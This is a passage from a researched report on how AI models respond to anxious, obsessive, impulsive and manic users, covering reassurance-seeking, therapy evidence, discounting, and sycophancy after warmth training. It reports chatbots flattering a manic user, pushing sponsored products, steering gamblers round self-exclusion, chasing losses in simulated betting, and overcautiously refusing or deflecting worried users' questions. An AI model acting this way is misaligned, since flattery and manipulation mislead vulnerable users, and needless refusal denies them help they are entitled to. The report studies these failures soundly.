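4. **Reward.** Because asking ended the fear, she is more likely to ask next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means that a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant.
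5. **Doubt again.** She wonders whether he looked at all four burners, and texts him again.

Her husband told the truth, and her first question was reasonable. But his answer ended her uncertainty before she could learn that she could cope with it. If she had waited, she would have come home to an undamaged kitchen. The psychologist Jordan Karr, who treats OCD, writes that people keep asking partly because they hope the reassurance will last this time.

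Exposure with response prevention (ERP), the leading psychological treatment for OCD, interrupts the cycle after the first step. The patient faces whatever triggers the doubt without performing the compulsion. The woman might cook breakfast, predict how likely a fire is, and leave the house without texting anyone. She learns from the difference between her prediction and what happens. Therapists used to think exposure worked mainly because fear fades with repetition. Many now think patients learn a new association with safety, which competes with the old fear without erasing it. On either account, she has to stay uncertain long enough to learn something, and a text from her husband ends the uncertainty too soon.

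When her husband answers the fifth text, he is accommodating her anxiety, which means changing his own behaviour to spare her distress in a way that keeps the problem going. Parents do the same when they speak for a shy child or sleep beside one who is afraid to be alone. Zaboski and colleagues report that when relatives do this, symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well. But the worse symptoms could also be causing the accommodation, because people who are more ill put more pressure on their families. A better test is to change what the relatives do and see whether the anxious person improves.

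### Treating the parents instead of the child

*Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test in 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders. The researchers randomly assigned 60 of the children to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the standard talking treatment. For the other 64, a therapist saw only the parents and taught them a programme called SPACE. Both treatments had 12 weekly one-hour sessions (NIH, *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*, 2019).

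SPACE trains parents to acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that the child can cope with it, rather than to be stern. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a report of a later trial, describes how parents choose one accommodation to reduce, announce the plan to the child in a letter, and move on to another once they have eliminated the first. For example, a father who checks the front door ten times every bedtime might write that from Monday he will check it once. When his daughter asks him to check again, he might say, "I know this is scary, and I know you can manage it."

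Evaluators who didn't know which treatment the children had received judged that about 60 per cent of each group no longer had an anxiety disorder afterwards. Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020) reports that 87.5 per cent of the SPACE group and 75.5 per cent of the CBT group improved significantly. The trial was designed to test whether SPACE was worse than CBT by more than a small margin, and it wasn't. Accommodation fell in both groups, but more with SPACE.

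This is the closest human test of changing how others respond to an anxious person instead of treating that person. The children recovered about as often as those who received CBT, even though no therapist spoke to them. A developer can similarly change how an assistant replies, but cannot directly change how anxious its users are.

The trial can't isolate the effect of reducing accommodation, because the parents also learned to respond more supportively. It had no untreated group, so it can't rule out that some of the children would have recovered without treatment. Lebowitz also developed SPACE himself. A child can't easily replace a parent, but an adult whose assistant stops answering can open a different one in seconds.

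### Why a chatbot might be worse than a friend

In 2026, Ashley Golden and the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude published a model in *npj Digital Medicine* of how general-purpose chatbots could keep OCD and anxiety disorders going. In an interview with Hepburn in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, Aboujaoude says that embarrassment, like other people's limited patience, discourages repeated questions. Someone who asks a partner about the stove for the fourth time starts to feel awkward, but doesn't with a chatbot. He also thinks that people get used to instant relief, so that nothing slower will calm them the next time they doubt.

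One patient, a perfectionist, used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip to be sure of the best route, connection and price. With a chatbot, it takes him 10 to 12 hours, because there is always another option to compare. Nothing in those conversations would sound anxious, and each comparison might be useful.

Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that people need for this learning. They list five features of a response that affect how much friction remains. The table applies them to someone worried about a rash.

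| Feature | A friend | An assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Replies after work | Replies in seconds |
| Certainty | "Looks fine, but I'm no doctor" | Often sounds like an expert |
| Fit | Answers the general worry | Can answer each detail of the fear |
| Cost of asking | Embarrassment, a favour owed | Almost nothing |
| Repetition | Loses patience | Can answer all night |

None of this is unique to AI. As they point out, a person who answered instantly, confidently and without limit would have the same effect, and a chatbot that hedged more would provide less certainty. An assistant can also make a fear worse by taking it too seriously. In their example, a user asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. The correct answer is no, but a model that mirrors the user at the judgement layer might go along with the fear and list unlikely ways it could happen.

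These are hypotheses. Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what people learn from exposure.

### What people with anxiety report

In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described using AI for compulsions, by asking it for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make decisions for them. Some said they asked a chatbot so as not to wear out their parents or friends. One poster suspected that their friends thought they had recovered, when the questions were now going to ChatGPT instead. If that is common, chatbots may hide the problem from the people most likely to notice it.

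The posts describe different experiences. One person said that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. Another said that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while a third said that a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions. Barkhuff argues that current chatbots harm people with OCD, but the posts can't establish that, because one researcher chose and coded them all and people who got helpful answers had less reason to post.

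The case report *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalized anxiety disorder and depression. In 2024, her boss suggested using AI for customer emails. Two years later, she used ChatGPT for about 90 per cent of her professional emails, asking "Does this read as aggressive?" and then "How about now?" She also uploaded text messages to find out whether a new partner was losing interest, and asked it to predict whether graduate schools would accept her. The predictions made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop asking for them.

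Hailey knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. It sometimes began by warning her that the answer would be hard to read. This made it more believable to her, but she still asked, "Are you just saying that?" A blunt tone didn't end the cycle of questions any more than a soothing one would have, because she could always doubt the next answer too.

She used ChatGPT more when she was uncertain. She could go for days without it when life was settled, but used it several times a day after a breakup. She never needed it to choose a present, because she trusted her own judgement there. She had written her university essays without AI but now felt unable to start a sentence, though she concluded that she had lost confidence rather than ability. Armstrong used no standardized measures and doesn't claim that ChatGPT caused the change.

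A survey at a German psychotherapy clinic shows how common such use might be. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, asked 812 new outpatients whether they had ever consulted a chatbot about their mental health, and 30 per cent had. Their counts imply that 40 per cent of patients with an anxiety disorder had done so, compared with 28 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, education and other diagnoses. The anxiety group didn't include patients on the basis of OCD, which has a separate diagnostic code.

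Some patients described repeatedly asking chatbots whether a symptom meant serious illness. When anxious, one asked what enlarged lymph nodes feel like and whether they could be cancer. Others used chatbots for grounding exercises, techniques for panic attacks or help in understanding a diagnosis. Of the 121 patients who had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, about two-thirds said it hadn't helped. Everyone took the survey only once, so the results can't show whether chatbots made anyone's anxiety better or worse.

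Simulations haven't filled that gap, because the conversations Weilnhammer and colleagues ran with simulated OCD patients were too short to show the effect of months of asking.

### Does relying on AI make people more anxious?

If reassurance from AI feeds anxiety, people who depend on AI should become more anxious over time. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), the Chinese study that Nagata and colleagues reviewed, found no sign of this. It surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice in 2022. The standardized effect of dependence in spring on anxiety in autumn was only 0.018 and not statistically significant, while the effect of anxiety in spring on dependence in autumn was 0.078.

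Among the teenagers, using AI to escape problems or avoid loneliness helped explain the link between anxiety and later dependence, but using it to find information did not. This fits the idea that the danger comes from using AI for relief rather than from using it a lot.

However, the study is a weak test of the reassurance cycle. The researchers collected the data around or before the release of ChatGPT, and their definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri, which can't hold a long conversation about a symptom. The five questions about dependence came from smartphone addiction scales, so they covered behavior such as failed attempts to cut down, not repeatedly asking about the same fear.

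A newer study used a more relevant scale, which covered relying on AI for reassurance. Liu, Gu and Shi (2026), in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, measured AI dependence in 1,451 Chinese students in January 2026 and anxiety in June. Dependence didn't directly predict anxiety. If anything, the more dependent students were slightly less anxious, because they were a little less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. But the researchers measured anxiety only once, so they couldn't tell whether students' anxiety had changed.

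Together, these two studies make it unlikely that depending on AI greatly increases anxiety in the average young person. They provide much less evidence about the minority who ask the same question over and over. They also offer a simpler explanation for the German survey, which is that people who are already anxious turn to chatbots.

There is also no good evidence that talking to a chatbot, even one built for therapy, reduces anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found no significant improvement in anxiety across eight studies. It suggests this may be partly because only one of the chatbots it reviewed used exposure.

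### One health question, five times

Suppose a man notices on Monday that his eyelid is twitching. On Friday evening, he asks his assistant about it.

| Time | His question | What is new | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.10 pm | "My eyelid's been twitching since Monday. Is it motor neurone disease?" | Everything | Tell him this is very unlikely, that tiredness, stress and caffeine are common causes, and that he should see a doctor if it lasts over two weeks, spreads or comes with weakness |
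| 7.25 pm | "My uncle died of it. Does that change anything?" | A family history | Explain that most cases aren't inherited and that he should mention his uncle to a doctor, but that a twitching eyelid alone is still very unlikely to be a sign of it |
| 8.05 pm | "So you're certain it isn't that?" | Nothing about his health | Say once that nobody can be certain from a description, and that the advice stands |
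| 9.30 pm | "What if I'm the rare case where it starts in the eye?" | Nothing | Point out that the facts haven't changed, without offering a new argument |
| 11.40 pm | "Just tell me one more time that I'm fine." | Nothing | Acknowledge the fear and decline to repeat the answer |

The first two answers give him information he didn't have and could act on. The third is borderline, because it is fair to ask how sure an assistant is, but an honest answer leaves him somewhat uncertain. By half past nine, he already has the answer and is repeating the question as a ritual to get relief.

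A ritual reply can be accurate and kind. At 9.30, the assistant might tell him, correctly, that the disease usually begins with weakness in an arm or a leg. This might comfort him for ten minutes, but he could then spend an hour testing his grip. Repeating the seven o'clock answer word for word would be no better, because it would teach him only that asking works.

A better reply would borrow from SPACE: "Nothing has changed since seven, so my answer hasn't either, and I don't think hearing it again would help for long. It's horrible to be left wondering about this. You can get through tonight without settling it."

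Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer questions that people ask repeatedly. This would be dangerous if the assistant only counted questions. If the man's last message said that one side of his face had dropped and his arm felt weak, the assistant should tell him to call an ambulance, however many times he had already asked. It should also explain again if he repeats a question because the first answer was confusing. The assistant should decide based on whether he has a new fact or a new need for the information.

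### The cost of refusing the first question

An assistant with "anxious about health" in its memory profile might treat even the 7.10 question as a ritual. That would be a serious mistake, because anxious people get ill too. Doctors sometimes blame a physical symptom on a patient's mental health and miss the real cause, an error known as diagnostic overshadowing. An assistant working from a profile could do the same.

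Most people who ask a worried question just want the answer. About 2.3 per cent of Americans have OCD at some point, according to figures Barkhuff cites, so a single question is poor evidence of a compulsion. Karr writes that everyone needs reassurance occasionally and it can help people move on. Zaboski and colleagues warn that an environment where questions never get answered isn't ideal.

Refusing may do the most harm when someone is ashamed. Karr describes a study suggesting that people are more likely to seek reassurance online, instead of from someone they know, when they feel ashamed or fear being judged. A new mother who has a sudden, unwanted image of hurting her baby might tell a chatbot before she tells anyone else. She needs to hear at least once that such thoughts are common and that having one is different from wanting to act on it. If the assistant refuses to discuss it, she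 may conclude that she is dangerous. The assistant could also tell her in its first answer that OCD exists and is treatable, which matters because up to three-quarters of American cases are undiagnosed, according to a report Barkhuff cites.

Answering a question the first time does little harm, even to someone with OCD, because it adds one repetition to a habit they already have, while refusing could delay a diagnosis. By the fifth time they ask, they already have the information, so declining to repeat it does much less harm.

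It also matters whether the person has agreed to this. Patients choose ERP, and parents in SPACE announce their plan before they change anything. Aboujaoude suggests that users write instructions telling a chatbot to limit conversations about certain topics if they become repetitive. Karr asks clients to set a timer when they want reassurance, starting with five minutes and gradually waiting longer. The man with the twitching eyelid could combine the two by telling his assistant when he is calm, "If I ask about the same symptom again and nothing's changed, make me wait an hour." If the assistant then made him wait at 9.30 on a bad Friday, it would be doing what he had asked.

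## What happens when an assistant matches impulsivity or elation?

The man with the twitching eyelid could set limits while calm on what he asked for when frightened. Impulsive people have the same difficulty with purchases, bets and angry messages, because what they want in the moment often differs from what they wanted an hour before. If their assistant can spend their money, matching their speed can harm them more than matching a worried tone would.

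### The parts of impulsivity

"Impulsive" covers several tendencies that don't always go together. According to *Recommendations for applying a multi-dimensional model of impulsive personality*, Whiteside and Lynam found four of them by analysing ten existing questionnaires, and Cyders and colleagues added a fifth, positive urgency, in 2007.

| Part | Meaning | What an assistant that matched it might do |
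|---|---|---|
| Negative urgency | Acting rashly when upset | Send the midnight resignation |
| Positive urgency | Acting rashly when elated | Book flights for eight friends during a celebration |
| Lack of premeditation | Acting without thinking first | Skip the cancellation terms |
| Lack of perseverance | Getting bored and giving up | Drop a half-finished tax return when the user changes the subject |
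| Sensation seeking | Looking for new and exciting experiences | Suggest paragliding instead of a museum |

Matching sensation seeking is often harmless, since someone who likes risk and chooses paragliding will probably still be glad of it next week. Urgency is different because it depends on a mood that will pass, and psychologists measure it partly by asking about regret. *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* gives a sample questionnaire item for negative urgency: "When I feel rejected, I will often say things that I later regret." A memory profile that lists only "impulsive" doesn't distinguish people who agree with that statement from people who enjoy paragliding.

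### Why the answer depends on when the assistant asks

Impulsive people also tend to discount the future steeply, which means that a reward loses much of its value to them if they have to wait for it. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives a formula from the psychologist James Mazur:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay, and *V* is what the reward is worth to the person now. The larger *k* is, the more steeply the person discounts.

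Suppose a user has a *k* of 0.05 a day and can have £100 today or £150 in 30 days. The £150 is worth 150 / (1 + 0.05 × 30) = £60 to them now, so they take the £100. If both payments are moved 60 days later, the £100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.05 × 60) = £25 and the £150 is worth 150 / (1 + 0.05 × 90), or about £27, so the same user prefers to wait for the larger payment.

| Days until the £100 | Value now of the £100 | Value now of the £150, 30 days later | Choice |
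|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £60 | £100 |
| 20 | £50 | £43 | £100 |
| 40 | £33 | £33 | No preference |
| 60 | £25 | £27 | £150 |

If the user discounted at a constant rate, as with compound interest, this reversal would never happen. Thirty extra days would always reduce a payment's value by the same proportion, so the user would prefer the same payment no matter how far in the future both were.

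If an assistant asks this user in January about a payment due in March, they will say they want to wait, but if it asks on the day, they will say they want the money now. Both answers are sincere, and nothing in the formula justifies treating the patient one as the real one. Someone who takes the £100 may have a bill to pay. Kelley and Riedl's benchmark avoids this difficulty only because the deeper wish is given in each scenario.

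*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* notes that steep discounting is correlated with many kinds of unhealthy behaviour, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. Real choices also don't follow the formula exactly. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, point out that choices vary from trial to trial and with how researchers describe the rewards. They propose that people weigh the future sensibly but picture only a short stretch of it. In one study they cite, people completed a story about a man thinking about his future. Heroin users wrote about the next nine days on average, while comparable people who didn't use heroin wrote about the next 4.7 years.

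### How an assistant removes the pause

Suppose that at eleven at night a man sees a used van for sale and decides to quit his job and sell coffee from it. Without an assistant, he would have to write to the seller, find his bank card and draft a resignation letter. Each of these chores happens to give him time to notice that he hasn't seen the engine.

Suppose an elated user wants to put a deposit on a van. An assistant that matched his pace would leave him little time for second thoughts. If it also wrote "This is your moment!", it would prolong the mood that made the van look like a good idea. This is a particular risk for someone high in positive urgency, the tendency to act rashly when in a very good mood. If the assistant had only talked with him, he could still wake up the next morning, feel foolish and do nothing. But once it has paid a non-refundable deposit of £2,000, changing his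 mind would lose him that money. A bet, a trade or a sent message is also hard to undo.

The assistant could match his pace and still leave the decision open: "Good-looking van. You can't get the £2,000 back, so I haven't paid it. The seller does viewings from ten tomorrow. Want one?" Waiting is also risky, because someone else might buy the van overnight.

### Do waiting periods and commitments work?

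Some of the strongest evidence for delaying a purchase comes from handguns, where the stakes are far higher. In 2017, Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared American states as they introduced or dropped waiting periods. They estimated that a delay of a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent. The states weren't randomly assigned, so other changes could explain some of the reduction.

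In experiments with money, Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova reported in 2022, people chose more patiently when they had to wait between learning their options and picking one. A wait after the choice may help less. Many countries let customers cancel certain purchases for a few days afterwards, but American businesses that had to offer this right told the law professor Jeff Sovern in a survey that customers rarely used it. Perhaps few regretted buying, or cancelling was too much trouble. Either way, an assistant that buys first and offers a refund later doesn't give the user the same protection as one that waits before buying.

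A commitment device is an arrangement people make to restrict their own later choices. In 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported on a Philippine bank that offered some customers an account they couldn't withdraw from until a date or amount they had chosen. Only 28 per cent accepted, but after a year savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a comparison group. Women whose answers showed the reversal in the table above were more likely to open an account, which suggests that some people know they will change their minds and want help sticking to their plans.

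Newall and Peacey point out that commitments have a drawback, because circumstances change and a person may need the locked-up money. They suggest helping people think further ahead instead. The assistant might ask the man with the van how he would pay his rent in February, when fewer people buy coffee outdoors. Their model is theoretical, though they cite a few experiments in which this kind of prompt helped.

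An assistant can also help people break a commitment. Many countries let gamblers ban themselves from betting sites, which is called self-exclusion. In *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) report that journalists posing as gamblers tested seven chatbots in ten European countries. Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok promoted unlicensed casinos and ways around self-exclusion. The test doesn't show how often real gamblers ask for such help, but people who ban themselves have already made clear that they want their decision to stop gambling to override later urges to bet.

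### Shopping, betting and trading with AI

Hardly any research shows how a fast or excited assistant affects an impulsive user. The nearest studies are about persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. A fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". When the chatbot was told to promote these, 61 per cent of its users picked one, compared with 22 per cent of those who used the search page.

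Afterwards, people could keep their book or swap it for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so the chatbot changed which book people chose without making them want a book more. People enjoyed shopping with a chatbot more than with the search page, but were no more confident that the book suited them. Because everyone had to choose a book, the experiment can't show whether a chatbot would have persuaded someone to make an unplanned purchase.

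Records of real conversations don't settle this either. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) found 67 conversations in a company's database about buying something. The assistant suggested products, places to buy them or ways to choose in 52 of them, and steered the user away from a particular option in one. No user later said whether they had bought anything.

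An assistant that bets or trades could add bad judgement of its own. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave models 100 dollars to play a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time, so each dollar bet lost ten cents on average. When the stake was fixed in advance, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2 to 5 per cent of games. When it could choose a new stake each round, up to the same limit of 70 dollars, it went bankrupt in 85 per cent. Raising the limit made no difference. The increase came from letting the model choose again after a loss, when human gamblers also try to win their money back.

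In a repeat of the comparison, Llama 3.1 8B often refused to bet at all if the stake was fixed, which explains part of the gap. The model is also small and old, and the effect was much weaker in another small model, Gemma 2 9B, whose bankruptcy rate rose from 1 to 15 per cent. No human took part, so the models were not mirroring a user. But an assistant that chases losses would serve a user with the same habit badly, and agreeing on the stake before the first bet might restrain both of them.

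### Elation and mania

Most elation is harmless, and people like to share it. In 2004, the psychologist Shelly Gable and colleagues found that couples were happier together when partners responded enthusiastically to each other's good news. When a user writes "I got the job!", an assistant should share the excitement rather than reply with a list of things to check in the contract.

The danger is greatest in mania, where simulated users drew some of the worst replies in SIM-VAIL. *Social and environmental variables as predictors of mania* (Johnson and Weinberg, 2022) reviewed 30 studies that followed people over time, mostly people with bipolar disorder, who have episodes of mania and often depression. Manic symptoms tended to increase after people reached a goal, such as finishing a degree or getting married. Other pleasant events seemed to matter less. Setting new goals and spending more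 time on them also predicted more symptoms over the following months.

*Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* (Luksaite, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which someone in a high mood thinks they can achieve anything and works without a break, and the work lifts their mood further. An assistant could speed up this loop by praising each plan and suggesting the next step. It could also keep the person awake, and Johnson and Weinberg found one study in which events that disrupted sleep predicted worse symptoms.

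A user may well want an assistant that matches their elation. In the studies that Luksaite and colleagues reviewed, people said mania gave them energy, confidence and creativity. The reviewers estimate that 25 to 30 per cent of people with bipolar disorder have mixed feelings about mania. It has also led some people to spend until they faced bankruptcy. An assistant can keep suggesting business ideas to an elated user at any hour of the night.

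In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard describes pretending to be at least mildly manic in a conversation with ChatGPT. It drafted a flirtatious text to a waitress who had served his family dinner and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency that followed the planets. When he revealed the pretence, ChatGPT described the risk accurately, so he suggests that a model could check for this risk in the background. This was a single conversation that he steered towards problematic responses. His group has since searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients, and Aarhus University's *New research* reports several cases in which chatbots seemed to have done harm, mainly by worsening delusions but possibly also mania.

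The transcript that Shah and Morrin obtained from the man who became manic after taking drugs shows how an assistant can discourage impulsive actions while encouraging an inflated view of oneself. ChatGPT sensibly told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts. But when he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, it told him he had "a billion-pound brain", and it offered him branding advice for his revelations. This praise gave him a reason to ignore the advice about his job.

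Arguing with an elated user might not be safer than matching his mood. Johnson and Weinberg found that conflict with family and criticism from parents predicted worse manic symptoms in several studies, mostly of adolescents, whereas general support from others made no clear difference. Being contradicted by an assistant is different from arguing with one's parents, but the finding is a reason for the assistant to try to slow the user's spending without disputing how wonderful he feels.

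### Grandiosity and narcissism

Grandiosity is an inflated sense of one's own importance or ability. In mania it comes and goes with the mood, while in narcissism it is a lasting trait. *Compassion Focused Group Therapy* cites research in which people prone to bipolar disorder set very ambitious goals for fame, wealth and political influence. They reacted strongly to success and, unless they were depressed, less strongly to failure. If they treat an assistant's replies the same way, they may remember the praise but not the caveats.

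People with narcissistic traits may find it especially hard to stop using a flattering assistant. Kırcaburun (2026), in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, surveyed 677 adults who used AI several times a week. More narcissistic people reported more problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut down (a correlation of 0.29). Competitiveness (0.41) and discomfort with uncertainty (0.35) were more strongly linked to problematic use, and competitiveness statistically accounted for much of the association with narcissism. Narcissistic people may want an advantage over their colleagues more than they want compliments.

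The average score for problematic use was 1.86 out of 5, so the survey provides little evidence about serious cases. It also relied on self-reports collected at a single point in time, so it can't show whether narcissistic people are drawn to AI or AI makes people more narcissistic. It didn't record whether anyone's assistant flattered them. Flattery is still a plausible risk because the models in PersistBench failed most often on questions that gave them a chance to confirm the user's self-image.

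### The case for speed

People value spontaneity, and most quick decisions are small or easy to undo. Someone who buys concert tickets in a rush of enthusiasm may have a wonderful evening or waste £40. If an assistant asked "Are you sure?" every time, users would find it tiresome and soon learn to say yes without reading the question, even when the stakes were high.

A burst of energy does not mean that someone is ill. Luksaite and colleagues warn that clinicians often dismiss what patients like about their high moods as a lack of insight. An assistant that knew of a user's bipolar disorder and responded to every new project with concern would make the same mistake and give the user a good reason to hide the next project.

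Acting quickly can even serve a person's long-term interests. People who steeply discount the future grab immediate pleasures, but they also put off unpleasant tasks whose benefits come later. Newall and Peacey cite a study in which up to 46 per cent of students nearly always or always procrastinated over a term paper. A procrastinator's resolve may be brief, and they could lose it if the assistant delays. If a user writes "Book the dentist before I chicken out", the assistant should book the dentist, even though the request is impulsive.

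## Can an assistant adapt its manner without adopting the trait?

For the midnight resignation and the coffee van, it seemed best for the assistant to match the user's manner but keep its own judgement. That works only if a model can change its manner without changing its judgement. Good doctors do this when they comfort a frightened patient without softening the diagnosis. But language models learned both manner and judgement from human writing, where people who are being kind often avoid hard truths, so a model trained to sound kind may learn to avoid them too.

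### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this in a study published in *Nature*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer, with more empathy, validation and informal language but the same facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. (The numbers give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it adjusts as it learns.)

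The researchers asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers. The warm versions had higher error rates in every subject, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In a summary of the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a warm model that was asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, which is a myth, and replied that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

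The gap changed when users added something personal or stated a wrong belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

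These figures come from separate statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. The first two are below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract, and the other three are near the bottom of that range. But the result for sadness is large and matters for hopeless users, who may be most likely to get a warm reply and least able to spot a mistake in it. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap.

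Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether the warmth training had damaged the models more generally. The warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but that explained little of the gap in accuracy. In the most important check, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so training on the conversations did not by itself make the models less accurate.

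The warm models were warm to everyone, so the study did not test mirroring. It does show that training meant to change only a model's manner can also change its judgement.

### Was warmth to blame?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation: training a model on new material can make it worse at whatever that material leaves out. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The original replies often did as much damage. DeepSeek's maths score, for example, fell by 27 points after training on the original replies and by 23 after the warm ones.

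This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't refute it. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters on roughly ten times as many conversations as the *Nature* study, whose cold test used models with at least 32 billion. Small models may get worse after almost any extra training, while larger ones get worse mainly when the training makes them warm. Running both checks on the same large model would help show whether warmth itself causes the decline.

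Shi and colleagues then tried a smaller set of examples that resembled the test questions, with a tone chosen for each situation: direct for maths, professional for medicine, firm for users with mistaken beliefs and warm for users in distress. Accuracy mostly fell less than before, which suggests developers can change a model's tone without losing much of its knowledge. But matching the tone did little to stop the models from agreeing with users. On a sycophancy test, Llama's share of independent answers rose only from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent.

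Separating manner from judgement may be harder when a model speaks as if it had the feeling itself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version of the reactions came from someone who believed they were incapable, and another from someone who believed they were capable. The "incapable" models were about three to six times as likely as the "capable" ones to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly.

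Those reactions expressed a belief as well as a tone, so the result doesn't show that an anxious style alone would have the same effect. But the result is a reason to prefer "You're worried about the scan" to a reply that sounds worried. Training an assistant to voice its users' fears might also make it less likely to give them information it has.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest method is to change the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation starts. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FIGS* with a simulated user who kept pushing for a particular answer over five messages. A second model judged whether the assistant was sycophantic and, separately, whether it responded properly to what the user had shared about their feelings and circumstances. For example, if a man says his friends humiliated him for believing the earth is flat,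 a model that agrees with him fails the first test, and a model that lectures him on physics without mentioning the humiliation fails the second.

With an ordinary prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 per cent of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy. A prompt telling them to put accuracy first greatly reduced this, but made all eight colder. A third, balanced prompt told models to hold their position under pressure and also to acknowledge what users had said about themselves. The table gives the failure rates for two of the four models tested with all three prompts.

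| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 5.5% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7% | 42% | 3% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 25% | 0.9% | 8% | 0.9% or less |

This is the best evidence that a current model can hold its position and still be kind. The balanced prompt probably scores better here than it would elsewhere, because the researchers tuned it to their own scoring rules. The conversations were also only five messages long, and Luthra's informal tests suggested that a brief instruction to be honest loses its effect within a few turns.

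A model that resists pressure could also become stubborn, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this in its title. The *FIGS* results are more reassuring, because no model refused to change its answer when the user supplied good evidence, even with the accuracy prompt.

An assistant can also become so careful about emotion that it fails to give a frightened person the information they need, such as a drug dose. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical questions, the accuracy of the ordinary version of Llama 8B fell from 43 to 29 per cent. The model sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

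### Choosing which memories to use

Another approach is to withhold a memory from requests where it could distort the answer. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) gives the example of a user who has owned bitcoin since 2013. If they ask how to buy bitcoin, the assistant can adapt the manner of its answer by skipping the basics. If they ask what to invest in, the memory is evidence of their experience but not that bitcoin would be a good investment, so it should not change the assistant's judgement.

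The simplest filter measures how similar each memory is to the question and discards those below a cut-off. In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues found that a strict cut-off reduced sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 per cent, largely because the assistant no longer had access to what it had stored about the user. It also failed to make full use of helpful memories 97 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent. Having a second model pick the relevant memories preserved more of the useful ones but barely reduced sycophancy.

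*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective filter. A model labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and decides whether the question needs an objective or a personal answer. Based on both judgements, the system keeps the memory, drops it or adds a warning such as "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact". The filter made all four models tested less sycophantic on questions of fact. Llama 8B's average accuracy across all the tasks was 44 per cent with the filter, compared with 14 per cent when the system dropped every memory.

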